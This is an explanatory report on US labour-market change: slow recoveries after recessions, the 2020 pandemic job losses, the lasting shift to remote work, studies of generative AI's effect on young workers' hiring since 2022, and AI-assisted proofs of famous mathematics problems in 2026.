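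The United States was unusual. In the 1970s and 1980s, American employment grew by more than five percentage points on average in the first two years of a recovery, according to Graetz and Michaels. In recoveries since the 1990s, it has grown by less than one percentage point over the same period.

These results do not directly contradict Jaimovich and Siu, who studied when occupations shrank rather than how fast industries recovered. An industry can return to its old size with fewer clerks and more analysts. But Graetz and Michaels also found that middle-skill employment, which includes many routine jobs, did not recover more slowly. That is fairly strong evidence against the idea that technology produces this pattern wherever it spreads.

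American employers may have adopted the technology differently, or American institutions may have mattered more. A summary by IZA, a labour economics institute in Germany, includes two of the possibilities that Graetz and Michaels raise. Longer unemployment benefits may have made people slower to accept jobs, and weaker unions may have made it easier for firms to replace workers during a slump. If weaker unions were the reason, technology would still have played a role, but only where employers were free to use a recession to replace workers.

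### Spring 2020

American employers cut 20.5 million jobs in April 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (Beach, 2020, *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release*). That is at least ten times the Economic Innovation Group's estimate of the jobs lost in the whole China shock, and about eight months of ordinary lay-offs and closures by the Group's count. Unlike those ordinary losses, the April cuts were not offset by job growth elsewhere.

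In April 2020, the US unemployment rate rose by 10.3 percentage points to 14.7%. This was the highest rate and the largest monthly rise since the series began in 1948. A rise of that size adds about 3.4 points to a three-month average, nearly seven times the half-point increase that triggers the Sahm rule. The official rate was still too low, because survey staff recorded many people as employed but absent from work when they should have been recorded as temporarily laid off. Counting them as unemployed would have added almost five points.

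Every major industry lost jobs during the 2020 pandemic, including health care, which lost 1.4 million as dentists and doctors closed their offices. Hotels, restaurants and entertainment lost 47% of their jobs, roughly three times the national rate.

The committee that dates American recessions announced in June 2020 that the economy had peaked in February, only four months earlier (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020*, 2020). That was probably the shortest delay ever, according to Diebold (2020) in *Fastest-Ever NBER Recession Dating*.

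Output was normal in January and February 2020 but fell so steeply in March that the first-quarter total was lower than the previous quarter's. The committee therefore dated the quarterly peak to the last quarter of 2019 and the monthly peak to February 2020. It declared a recession without knowing whether the decline would last more than a few months, because the fall was so deep and widespread.

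NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) put the low point of the pandemic recession in April 2020. At two months, it was the shortest American recession on record; the previous shortest, in 1980, lasted six. The committee took four months to recognise the start but fifteen to recognise the end, even though all its indicators pointed to the same month.

Of the 23.1 million people unemployed in April 2020, 18.1 million were on temporary lay-off and expected to go back. The job losses that spring were sudden, broad and visible, but most of them did not lead to a lasting change in the economy, and the change in where people worked lasted longer.

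### Sixty years of remote work, most of it in one spring

Working from home had been spreading slowly since the 1960s. The figures below come from *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023), *Work from home, AI, and the labor market* (Davis, 2024) and *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They count only full days worked from home.

| Date | Share of paid workdays at home, United States |
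|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.4% |
| 1975 | 0.6% |
| 1995 | 2.2% |
| 2005 | 3.4% |
| 2019 | 7.2% |
| Peak in 2020 | 61.5% |
| June 2023 | 28% |
| July 2026 | about 26% |

The peak is somewhat inflated because waiters and shop staff who couldn't work from home often did not work at all, so they dropped out of the count. If the 22 million people who stopped working in April 2020 had carried on at their usual workplaces, the peak would have been roughly 53%. The recent figures are also approximate. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Work from Home* that American surveys disagree widely until researchers adjust them to the same definition and age group. After adjustment, their preferred estimate for 2025 was that a quarter of paid workdays were worked from home.

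Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting increase to almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace. The number depends on how one extends the old trend. Between 2005 and 2019 the share rose by about 0.27 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would have reached 26% in the late 2080s. If it had instead kept growing by the same percentage, having slightly more than doubled in those 14 years, it would have reached 26% by about 2043. On either assumption, the pandemic brought the change forward by decades.

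The tools for remote work were ready before 2020. Zoom, Teams, Slack and Dropbox did not exist in 2000, and almost no American adults had broadband at home. By 2018, more than 70% had it. Barrero and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of American workers before the pandemic had jobs they could do entirely from home. Actual remote work in 2019 was about a fifth of that.

One obstacle was that remote work is awkward for a team when only some members do it. Davis gives the example of a team of five, which can never meet with everyone in the room if one member always works remotely or if each stays home on a different weekday. Someone on such a team who asked to work from home in 2015 would have changed every meeting for four colleagues, who might have had no camera and no habit of sharing files online.

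A firm also could not easily find out how well remote work would go by trying it alone. If its customers and suppliers still expected visits, a failed trial would show only that remote work fails when nobody else is doing it. The pandemic made everyone try at the same time, much as a telephone cutover moved every subscriber at once. Barrero, Bloom and Davis argue that this produced information that had been hard or impossible to get.

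In surveys of tens of thousands of people in 27 countries, the average worker reported being better at working from home than they had expected. Employers also planned more remote days for the workers who had been most pleasantly surprised. This supports the explanation, though it relies on workers' own judgement of their productivity, and people who enjoy avoiding a commute may overrate it.

Other changes helped the shift last. Households and firms had paid for equipment, software companies had improved their products, and working from home had lost its stigma. Davis estimates that the average American worker would give up 8% of pay for the option to work from home two or three days a week.

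Unlike a telephone exchange, a workplace could run on-site and remote work side by side once everyone had the tools and the habit. Over the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26% split their week between on-site and remote work, and 12% were fully remote. By March 2024, 40% of work meetings had at least one remote participant, though people worked from home on far fewer than 40% of workdays.

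Most of the shift to working from home occurred among educated workers in certain industries. In 2026, people with graduate degrees worked 33% of their days at home, compared with 19% for those with no education beyond high school. In the first half of 2023, full-time employees in the information industry averaged about two and a half days a week at home, while those in hotels and restaurants averaged well under one.

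The new level is not quite fixed, but nothing suggests a return to 7%. Among people with graduate degrees, the share has fallen by about three points since 2023, when it was 36%. The national figure moved between 24.5% and 27.3% over one winter (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026, *Work from Home Rate*), so single months are a poor guide.

### Credit for the trigger and credit for the technology

The shift to remote work in 2020 depended on both the pandemic and the previous two decades, in which broadband and video calls became good enough. If the same virus had arrived in 2000, offices would have closed, but most of their staff could not have worked normally from home. A break test on the figures above would pick spring 2020, when the virus arrived, and would not show the gradual improvement in technology. Most people would also name the pandemic as the cause, and it is the only one of the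 two with a date they remember.

A clerk who is dismissed in a recession will reasonably blame the recession. If the employer then buys software and never refills the post, there is no second event for anyone to notice. The public can therefore agree that the recession caused the job loss and overlook the software's part in making it permanent.

Researchers have the same difficulty, because they can compare places more easily by how hard the trigger hit them than by what technology they had. Hershbein and Kahn compared cities with milder and more severe recessions, but employers in all of them could buy much the same software. Other research has found more remote work in countries and regions with longer and stricter lockdowns. Both comparisons show that the trigger mattered, but not how much would have changed without the technology.

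Measuring how much technology contributed requires comparing industries or firms that went through the same slump with different technology. Graetz and Michaels compared industries with more and less exposure to robots and found no difference in how fast jobs returned. The case that technology contributes to changes attributed to recessions is therefore good for remote work, where the tools had to exist first, and much weaker for routine jobs.

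Companies with the same technology can change by different amounts. In 2019, almost none of the advertisements for engineers at Tesla, Ford, General Motors and Honda offered any remote work. In 2022, the share was 45% at Honda, 23% at General Motors, 8% at Ford and zero at Tesla. The companies had access to the same software and had been through the same pandemic, so most of the difference probably came from their managers.

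People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a new technology for losses that had another cause. This risk is greatest when the technology is famous and the other cause is mundane, as with the weak hiring after 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and interest rates rose sharply.

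## Generative AI and American jobs since 2022

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a form of generative AI that writes text and computer code on request. By January it reportedly had more than 100 million users. Four years after its release, national job data show no sudden change that economists can attribute to this technology, but they do show a change concentrated among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. These workers have fallen steadily behind others of the same age, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused, partly because the Federal Reserve began its steepest interest rate rises in four decades in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

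### How far the mix of jobs has changed

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the occupations it can do should be shrinking as a share of all jobs. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, looks for this with a dissimilarity index, which measures how far the mix of occupations has moved since a starting date. The data come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The usual formula for such an index is:

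index = ½ × sum over all occupations of |share of workers now − share of workers at the start|

Suppose clerks fall from 20% of workers to 17%, carers rise from 10% to 12%, and everyone else rises from 70% to 71%. The changes add up to 6 percentage points, but this counts each move twice, so half of that, or 3% of workers, would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reports the lab's first results, which cover the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs changed slightly faster than in the early years of office computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady. Unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

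The lab's results were much the same a year later. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A Brookings review of the research reports that the occupational mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when Americans were leaving farms for factories and then offices.

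The index detects large national changes well but is poor at detecting harm to a small group. Suppose, purely for illustration, that workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 3% of the workforce, and a fifth of them end up in other kinds of work. The index rises by about 0.6 points. If employers keep the exposed occupations at their old size by retaining older staff, it may not rise at all, because it doesn't measure age. Yale's researchers acknowledge that they might miss harm they compare to a small fire on a stove, but say they would certainly detect the equivalent of a burning house. The blogger Dave Friedman adds that work can change a great deal while the job title stays the same, which a count of occupations would also miss.

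### A growing gap for workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly data on millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%.

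The researchers revised the paper in August 2026, using data up to June. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), compares young workers in highly exposed occupations with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. On the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

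The 19% gap is relative, so the number of jobs in the exposed occupations has fallen by less than 19% if other young workers have gained jobs. For example, if employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, a 19% shortfall would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed ones.

The gap has also opened gradually. If it was zero when ChatGPT came out, it grew by about 5.6 percentage points a year until July 2025 and about 4.4 points a year after that. By comparison, when an American town switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by at least half.

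Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people. Those who already have jobs exposed to AI are not leaving or losing them at a much higher rate. Victorian bootmaking declined in a similar way, as young men stopped entering the trade while older men carried on.

Some of the better evidence that AI has played a part comes from differences among the exposed occupations that a general slump in hiring would not obviously produce. The researchers used records of conversations with Claude to see whether people in each occupation mostly handed whole tasks to AI or used it to help with their own work. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people handed tasks over. Employment was flat or rising where they used AI for help, especially for experienced workers. The researchers also found that employment fell among young workers in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge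 and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in jobs that rely on skills learned through practice.

The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computing occupations, and when they adjust for exposure to interest rates and remote work. In the 2025 version, they also compared workers at the same firm in the same month, so a bad year for the whole firm would affect both sides of the comparison. The most exposed young workers still showed a relative decline of 16%.

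When Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data for the 2026 revision, their comparison within firms still gave a result in the same direction, but it depended more on how they set up the comparison. They also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive, say they cannot yet tell how much AI has caused, and see no widespread displacement across the economy. They have good evidence that young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason, and 19% may be too high for the country as a whole.

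The effects may differ by sex as well as by age. Women's jobs are on average more exposed to AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In a Pew Research Center analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) found that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations. Workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for much of the difference. This difference in growth does not show that women have lost jobs because of AI.

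### New graduates

Graduates looking for a first job depend entirely on hiring, so they should be among the first to suffer if employers recruit fewer juniors. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by the subject they studied. It scores each subject by the average AI exposure of the occupations its recent graduates had entered before ChatGPT. If 60% of a subject's graduates became programmers, with an exposure score of 0.9, and 40% became managers, with a score of 0.5, the subject would score 0.74. Because the score uses the jobs of earlier graduates, employers' later response to AI cannot affect it. Autor, Dorn and Hanson used the same principle to measure towns' exposure to Chinese imports.

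The September 2026 version of the paper reports that among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the decline came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no clear effect of AI on unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. They concentrated on June, July and August 2026. Young graduates' unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. The summer of 2026 might also have been the first when enough employers used AI for an effect to appear.

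Unemployment followed its usual seasonal pattern. It did not jump compared with the previous four summers or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Official statistics generally count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

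These findings are compatible with those of the Census paper. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop is employed, so the setback would appear in earnings records but not in unemployment figures. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with recent summers, which would already have been affected if the damage had built up gradually since 2022. The survey is much smaller than ADP's payroll records, so a modest change in a narrow age group is hard to detect.

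Comparing graduates with other young people can help separate the effects of AI from those of a general slowdown, because fewer young people without degrees work in jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for both groups over the past three years and concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. The rise in both groups is a good reason to think that something besides AI has reduced hiring, but AI could still have had a smaller, additional effect on graduates. Since 2022, unemployment has been higher among graduates aged 22 to 27 than among all workers, which was uncommon before, according to New York Fed data cited in University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree–now what?*.

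### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

In January 2026, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues published *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (revised in October), which argues that exposed occupations began to deteriorate too early for generative AI to be the original cause. They used monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025. For each occupation, they divided the number of people claiming benefits who had last worked in it by the number employed in it. The table gives the result, in percent, for the four most exposed of their 22 occupation groups and for construction, the least exposed.

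| Occupation group | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Business and finance | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Construction | 11.8 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Claims in the exposed occupations reached a low point in early 2022 and were already rising when ChatGPT appeared. After that, they levelled off or fell in most of these occupations. The increase since 2022 also looks less alarming when compared with pre-pandemic rates. In computing and mathematics, the rate for 2023 to 2025 was 87% higher than in 2022 but only 19% higher than in 2015 to 2019. All the other groups in the table were still below their pre-pandemic rates.

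Frank and colleagues conclude that an outside cause is more likely than earlier AI products to explain the early rise in claims. GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes computer code, became publicly available in June 2022, but it would have affected programmers, and claims also rose early in law, engineering and office work.

Frank and colleagues also sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure and ran a test of the kind Bai and Perron developed for series with several breaks. All five groups had breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. The three most exposed groups had one more, between April and June 2023. Claims flattened or fell after that break, whereas growing displacement should have pushed them up. This goes against reading the break as an effect of AI, even though it came a few months after ChatGPT and only in the more exposed groups.

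The test's dates are less precise than they seem. The researchers required at least 12 months between breaks, and in the two most exposed groups the last four breaks are exactly 12 months apart. After the April 2022 break, the next could come no earlier than April 2023, so the test could not also have placed one at ChatGPT's release. The test also detects changes in the average level of a series, not in its direction, and the average in exposed occupations was higher after 2022 than during it. The best evidence for the earlier start is therefore the visible upturn in the claims figures.

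A second weakness is that many new graduates cannot claim unemployment benefits, so the records leave out much of the group that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found to be worst affected. Frank and colleagues therefore examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles as well. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and the shortfall began before November 2022. The same classes were also less likely to get well-paid jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI, which suggests that graduate hiring was weak in general.

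Recent data from the profiles can mislead because the researchers had less time to follow the latest classes. In earlier years, graduates who entered exposed jobs had found them faster than their classmates found other work, but in 2023 and 2024 they seemed to take longer. This reversal disappeared when the researchers followed every class for the same number of months.

### Interest rates as a rival cause

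Several things changed for white-collar employers in 2022. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates, which makes borrowing to expand more expensive. Technology companies stopped the rapid hiring of the pandemic years, and job advertisements for software developers peaked early in the year and then fell sharply. A tax rule that took effect that year required companies to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. Frank and colleagues mention this rule as a possibility but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

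Of these causes, the researchers tested only interest rates in detail. Workers in exposed occupations normally claim unemployment benefits less often than others. In the researchers' statistical model, the claim rate in a fully exposed occupation is 66% lower than in an unexposed one when the Federal Reserve's rate is zero, but only 19% lower when the rate is 5%. Once the model accounts for this relationship, adding the period since ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more about the change in exposed occupations. Without the interest rate relationship, the same model shows a large and highly significant effect after the release.

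This result shows how easily a researcher could mistake the effect of interest rates for the effect of AI, but it does not show that interest rates were the cause. Before ChatGPT, the Federal Reserve's rate had been above 3% in only two months of the period studied, so the data include almost no time with high rates and no generative AI. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the model can barely separate the two, and they do not claim to have identified a cause. The Federal Reserve also tends to raise rates when the job market is strong, which makes any simple link between rates and unemployment hard to interpret.

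The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. If high rates were the main cause, the gap should have stopped growing or started to close, perhaps after a delay. They also found that by November 2022 exposed young workers had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline was more than a correction of pandemic hiring.

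The most likely explanation is that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the weakness in occupations exposed to AI, and that AI has since added to it among young workers, though the evidence for AI's effect is weaker.

ChatGPT's release is also an imperfect marker of when AI should have begun to affect jobs. Public awareness changed suddenly, but AI systems had been improving before the release and kept improving afterwards. Employers might also hold back from hiring because of what they expect AI to do later. A weak effect in 2023 would therefore be little guide to the effect in 2026, and Frank and colleagues stress that their finding about 2022 to 2025 is not a forecast.

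### Monitoring layoffs in California

Governments can monitor layoffs almost as they happen, because people apply for unemployment benefits soon after losing a job. California's employment department and the California Policy Lab, a university research centre, publish a monthly count of new claims from workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) shows no statewide surge in claims from these occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Their share of all claims had not risen significantly compared with the years before the pandemic.

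Some increases did not show in the statewide total. Claims rose among college-educated workers in exposed occupations and remained high through May 2026. They also rose sharply in exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area, and were particularly high in information and professional services. This pattern is closer to the "wired belt" that Chakravorti predicts than to the Economic Innovation Group's map, which shows little geographical variation in exposure. But the Bay Area also has many of the technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic, so AI is not the only explanation.

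In the figures for September 2026, losses did not appear to be accelerating. Claims from exposed occupations rose slightly during the month, but their three-month averages fell. The average fell from about 52,200 to 49,900 when exposure was measured by what AI could do in each occupation, and from about 71,800 to 65,300 when it was measured by how people already use AI. The tracker would probably show a sudden wave of layoffs within a month or two, but it would not show an employer's decision to stop recruiting.

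### Jobs that employers never offered

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The institute's researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

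Analysts have to estimate the number of missing jobs by extending the old trend and subtracting the actual number of jobs. The result depends heavily on the trend they assume. Starting from a hypothetical 50 million white-collar jobs, growth of 1.5% a year would produce about 1.6 million more jobs over six years than growth of 1% a year. A half-point change in the assumed growth rate could therefore create or remove a gap as large as the one the institute reported.

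The estimate also includes the effects of everything else that might have slowed white-collar employment growth, such as higher interest rates and earlier overhiring, so it cannot show how many jobs AI has prevented. It is still a useful measure of how weak white-collar hiring has been, and the difference between white-collar jobs and the rest suggests that the weakness is concentrated there.

A layoff is much easier to observe than a reduction in hiring. It happens on a particular day to a person who knows which employer made the decision and can usually claim benefits. If enough people lose their jobs at once, the local newspaper will report it. When a company hires 20 graduates instead of the usual 30, the ten who would have been hired do not know who they are. Hundreds of people may have applied, and each rejected applicant knows only that someone else got the job, or hears nothing. Some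 of the missing recruits find worse jobs, some return to university, and some stop looking, so they are counted in different statistics and there is no official figure for their total.

The harm also builds up slowly. If a company's junior staff are its last four years of recruits and it cuts its yearly intake by a third, the junior staff shrinks by only about 8% in the first year. The full reduction of a third takes four years, by which time managers may see the smaller intake as normal.

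Hiring in the United States has been slow for reasons that go well beyond AI. Morningstar's *ADP says businesses added the fewest new jobs in six months*, from the summer of 2026, describes a "low-hire, low-fire economy", with layoffs close to record lows. In such an economy, a first job is hard to find, but national unemployment can stay fairly low because few people are losing work.

Payroll records are better than benefit claims at showing such a change, because they record who starts work as well as who leaves. ADP and Stanford University have turned the research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues into a near real-time monitor called the Canaries Dashboard. Richardson's *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* introduces it as a way to follow AI's effects by career stage. The dashboard should detect a fall in hiring of young workers sooner than the unemployment rate does, but the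 cause is hard to establish, as it was in the original study.

Employers' explanations for hiring fewer people are not a reliable guide to AI's effect on jobs. Brookings points out that companies are under pressure to show that they use AI, and that a chief executive would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit that the company hired too many people after the pandemic. AI's effect on jobs could therefore be more visible than its size warrants, while the cases where companies really don't hire someone because of AI attract little attention.

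### Where the studies truly conflict

Many of the apparent contradictions between studies arise because they measure different things. Yale's index covers the whole workforce and ignores age, so it can stay steady while young programmers fall behind. California's unemployment claims can remain normal while employers hire fewer graduates. Other differences come from how the studies measure AI. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations score high on what AI could do but low on how much people currently use it, so two otherwise similar comparisons can place them in opposite groups.

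A more serious disagreement is over whether junior workers have suffered more than senior ones in the same occupations. In the ADP records, the gap appears only among young workers. Frank and colleagues cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who found that, in highly exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior positions had fallen at similar rates. Advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring, since a company can post one opening and hire five people, or none. But if AI were mainly replacing junior workers, advertisements for junior positions should have fallen further.

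Comparisons between firms also give conflicting results. One study cited by Frank and colleagues found that junior employment declined from 2023 at companies that advertised specialist generative AI positions, relative to companies that did not. An analysis by Federal Reserve economists found no reduction in hiring where AI adoption was highest. Neither result is conclusive, because companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, such as how fast they grew during the pandemic.

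The evidence on pay is at least as mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little effect on base pay. By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 using records of how people use Claude. Service workers had the largest decline, 24.3%, while top earners showed no significant effect.

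That last result is a reason for doubt, because people use Claude mostly for programming and writing. If AI were holding down wages, the effect should be easier to see among programmers and writers than among service workers. Low-paid workers got unusually large pay rises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and slower growth since then may partly be a return to normal. Frank and colleagues also cite an American survey that found small positive effects on wages, and Danish records that show no measurable effect on earnings even where nearly everyone uses chatbots at work.

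The Census paper's 13% fall in graduates' earnings could be correct even if employers have not cut pay for any particular job, because graduates may be taking worse-paid jobs in other sectors. Researchers would need records that follow individual workers between firms to distinguish this from a pay cut. To attribute either to AI, they would also need to know which of those firms had adopted it, when, and for which tasks. Frank and colleagues make a similar point about jobs, since almost every study so far has had to estimate exposure to AI from a list of tasks or from a single AI company's records.

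## Mathematics, share prices and public opinion: AI's most visible effects so far

AI's effects on hiring are hard to see, but some of its other effects drew attention immediately. In autumn 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and within days mathematicians were arguing about the future of their profession. At least twice, investors have cut companies' market value by hundreds of billions of dollars in a single day after news about AI. In December two AI companies announced that their models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Of these developments, only the one in mathematics has clearly changed how people work, and it affects a very small profession.

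### Famous problems solved in eleven weeks

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven unsolved problems. As Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, mathematicians had solved only one of them by the start of 2026. AI helped to solve two more that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Announced by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force | OpenAI |
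| 6 October | Two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a basic assumption about which problems are hard for computers | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, from particle physics, is mathematically well defined (half of another Clay problem) | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge |
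| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers | Alpöge, working with Claude |

Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Experts took about three years to check the only earlier solution to a Clay problem.

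AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity gives a rough idea of how sudden this was. At the old rate of one solution in 26 years, two solutions would have taken 52 years. They arrived within a year, so the jump is about 50 years, well above the group's ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. But the old rate is based on a single success, so the figure could easily have been 20 years or 100.

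It is also unclear when the change began. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) puts the tipping point in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a summer in which proposed AI proofs of decades-old conjectures appeared almost every week. Even so, many found the announcement of 8 September "sudden, almost violent". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that humans were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth".

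Mathematicians' papers suggest that working habits were changing well before that day. Abrishami found that 4% of math preprints acknowledged AI use in April and 25% did in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). By late November, about half of new papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, the share rose by about five percentage points a month until August and about eight a month after that. The September announcement may have sped up a change that had already begun.

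The share of papers that disclose AI use is an imperfect measure of how many use it. Some of the rise may come from authors reporting what they were already doing, as pressure to be open about it grew. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked every new paper in two fields over one week in September, partly to write to authors about their duty to report their methods. The growing number of papers could also raise the share. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever* reports a sharp increase in submissions and journals inundated with AI-written work. If mathematicians kept writing 100 papers a month without AI and other people added 100 written with it, half of all papers would use AI even if none of the original authors changed their habits. Most disclosed uses in August were modest, and only 6% of papers credited AI with a substantial contribution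 to the research.

### What mathematicians object to

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medallists accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but they objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians value them as a route to understanding. A human solution used to bring new methods, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists feared that a flood of true-or-false answers, announced in a rush, would bypass that process. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

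The Riemann proof strengthened their argument. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof unreadable to humans, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet learn much from the proof.

Others thought the medallists were defending a way of working that had to change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen points out that mathematicians already rely on arguments too long for any one person to absorb, and that a group of people can work out what an AI proof means. In the same publication's *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford admits to fearing for mathematicians' jobs, including Juhász's own, but argues that nobody should preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

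More proofs will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what mathematics is for. The dispute over credit is more practical. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof but said the company had not properly credited the human work behind it.

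Mathematicians have not agreed on who counts as the author of an AI proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the Leiden position as a political choice that does not follow from any abstract definition of an author. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) proposed a compromise in May. A company would be an author if it used a model that nobody else has, but not once it has released the model as a tool.

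### A turning point for one profession

The change in mathematics was fast and affected one occupation. Mathematicians agree about its cause, but in the weak market for graduate jobs, economists still can't separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates.

AI's effect on mathematics has not yet shown up as lost jobs. Tenured professors keep their posts, and universities mostly hire once a year, so employment would respond slowly even if demand for mathematicians collapsed. Any losses would also be hard to see in national figures. In a country with 160 million workers and, say, 30,000 research mathematicians, total employment would fall by only about 0.02% if all the mathematicians lost their jobs.

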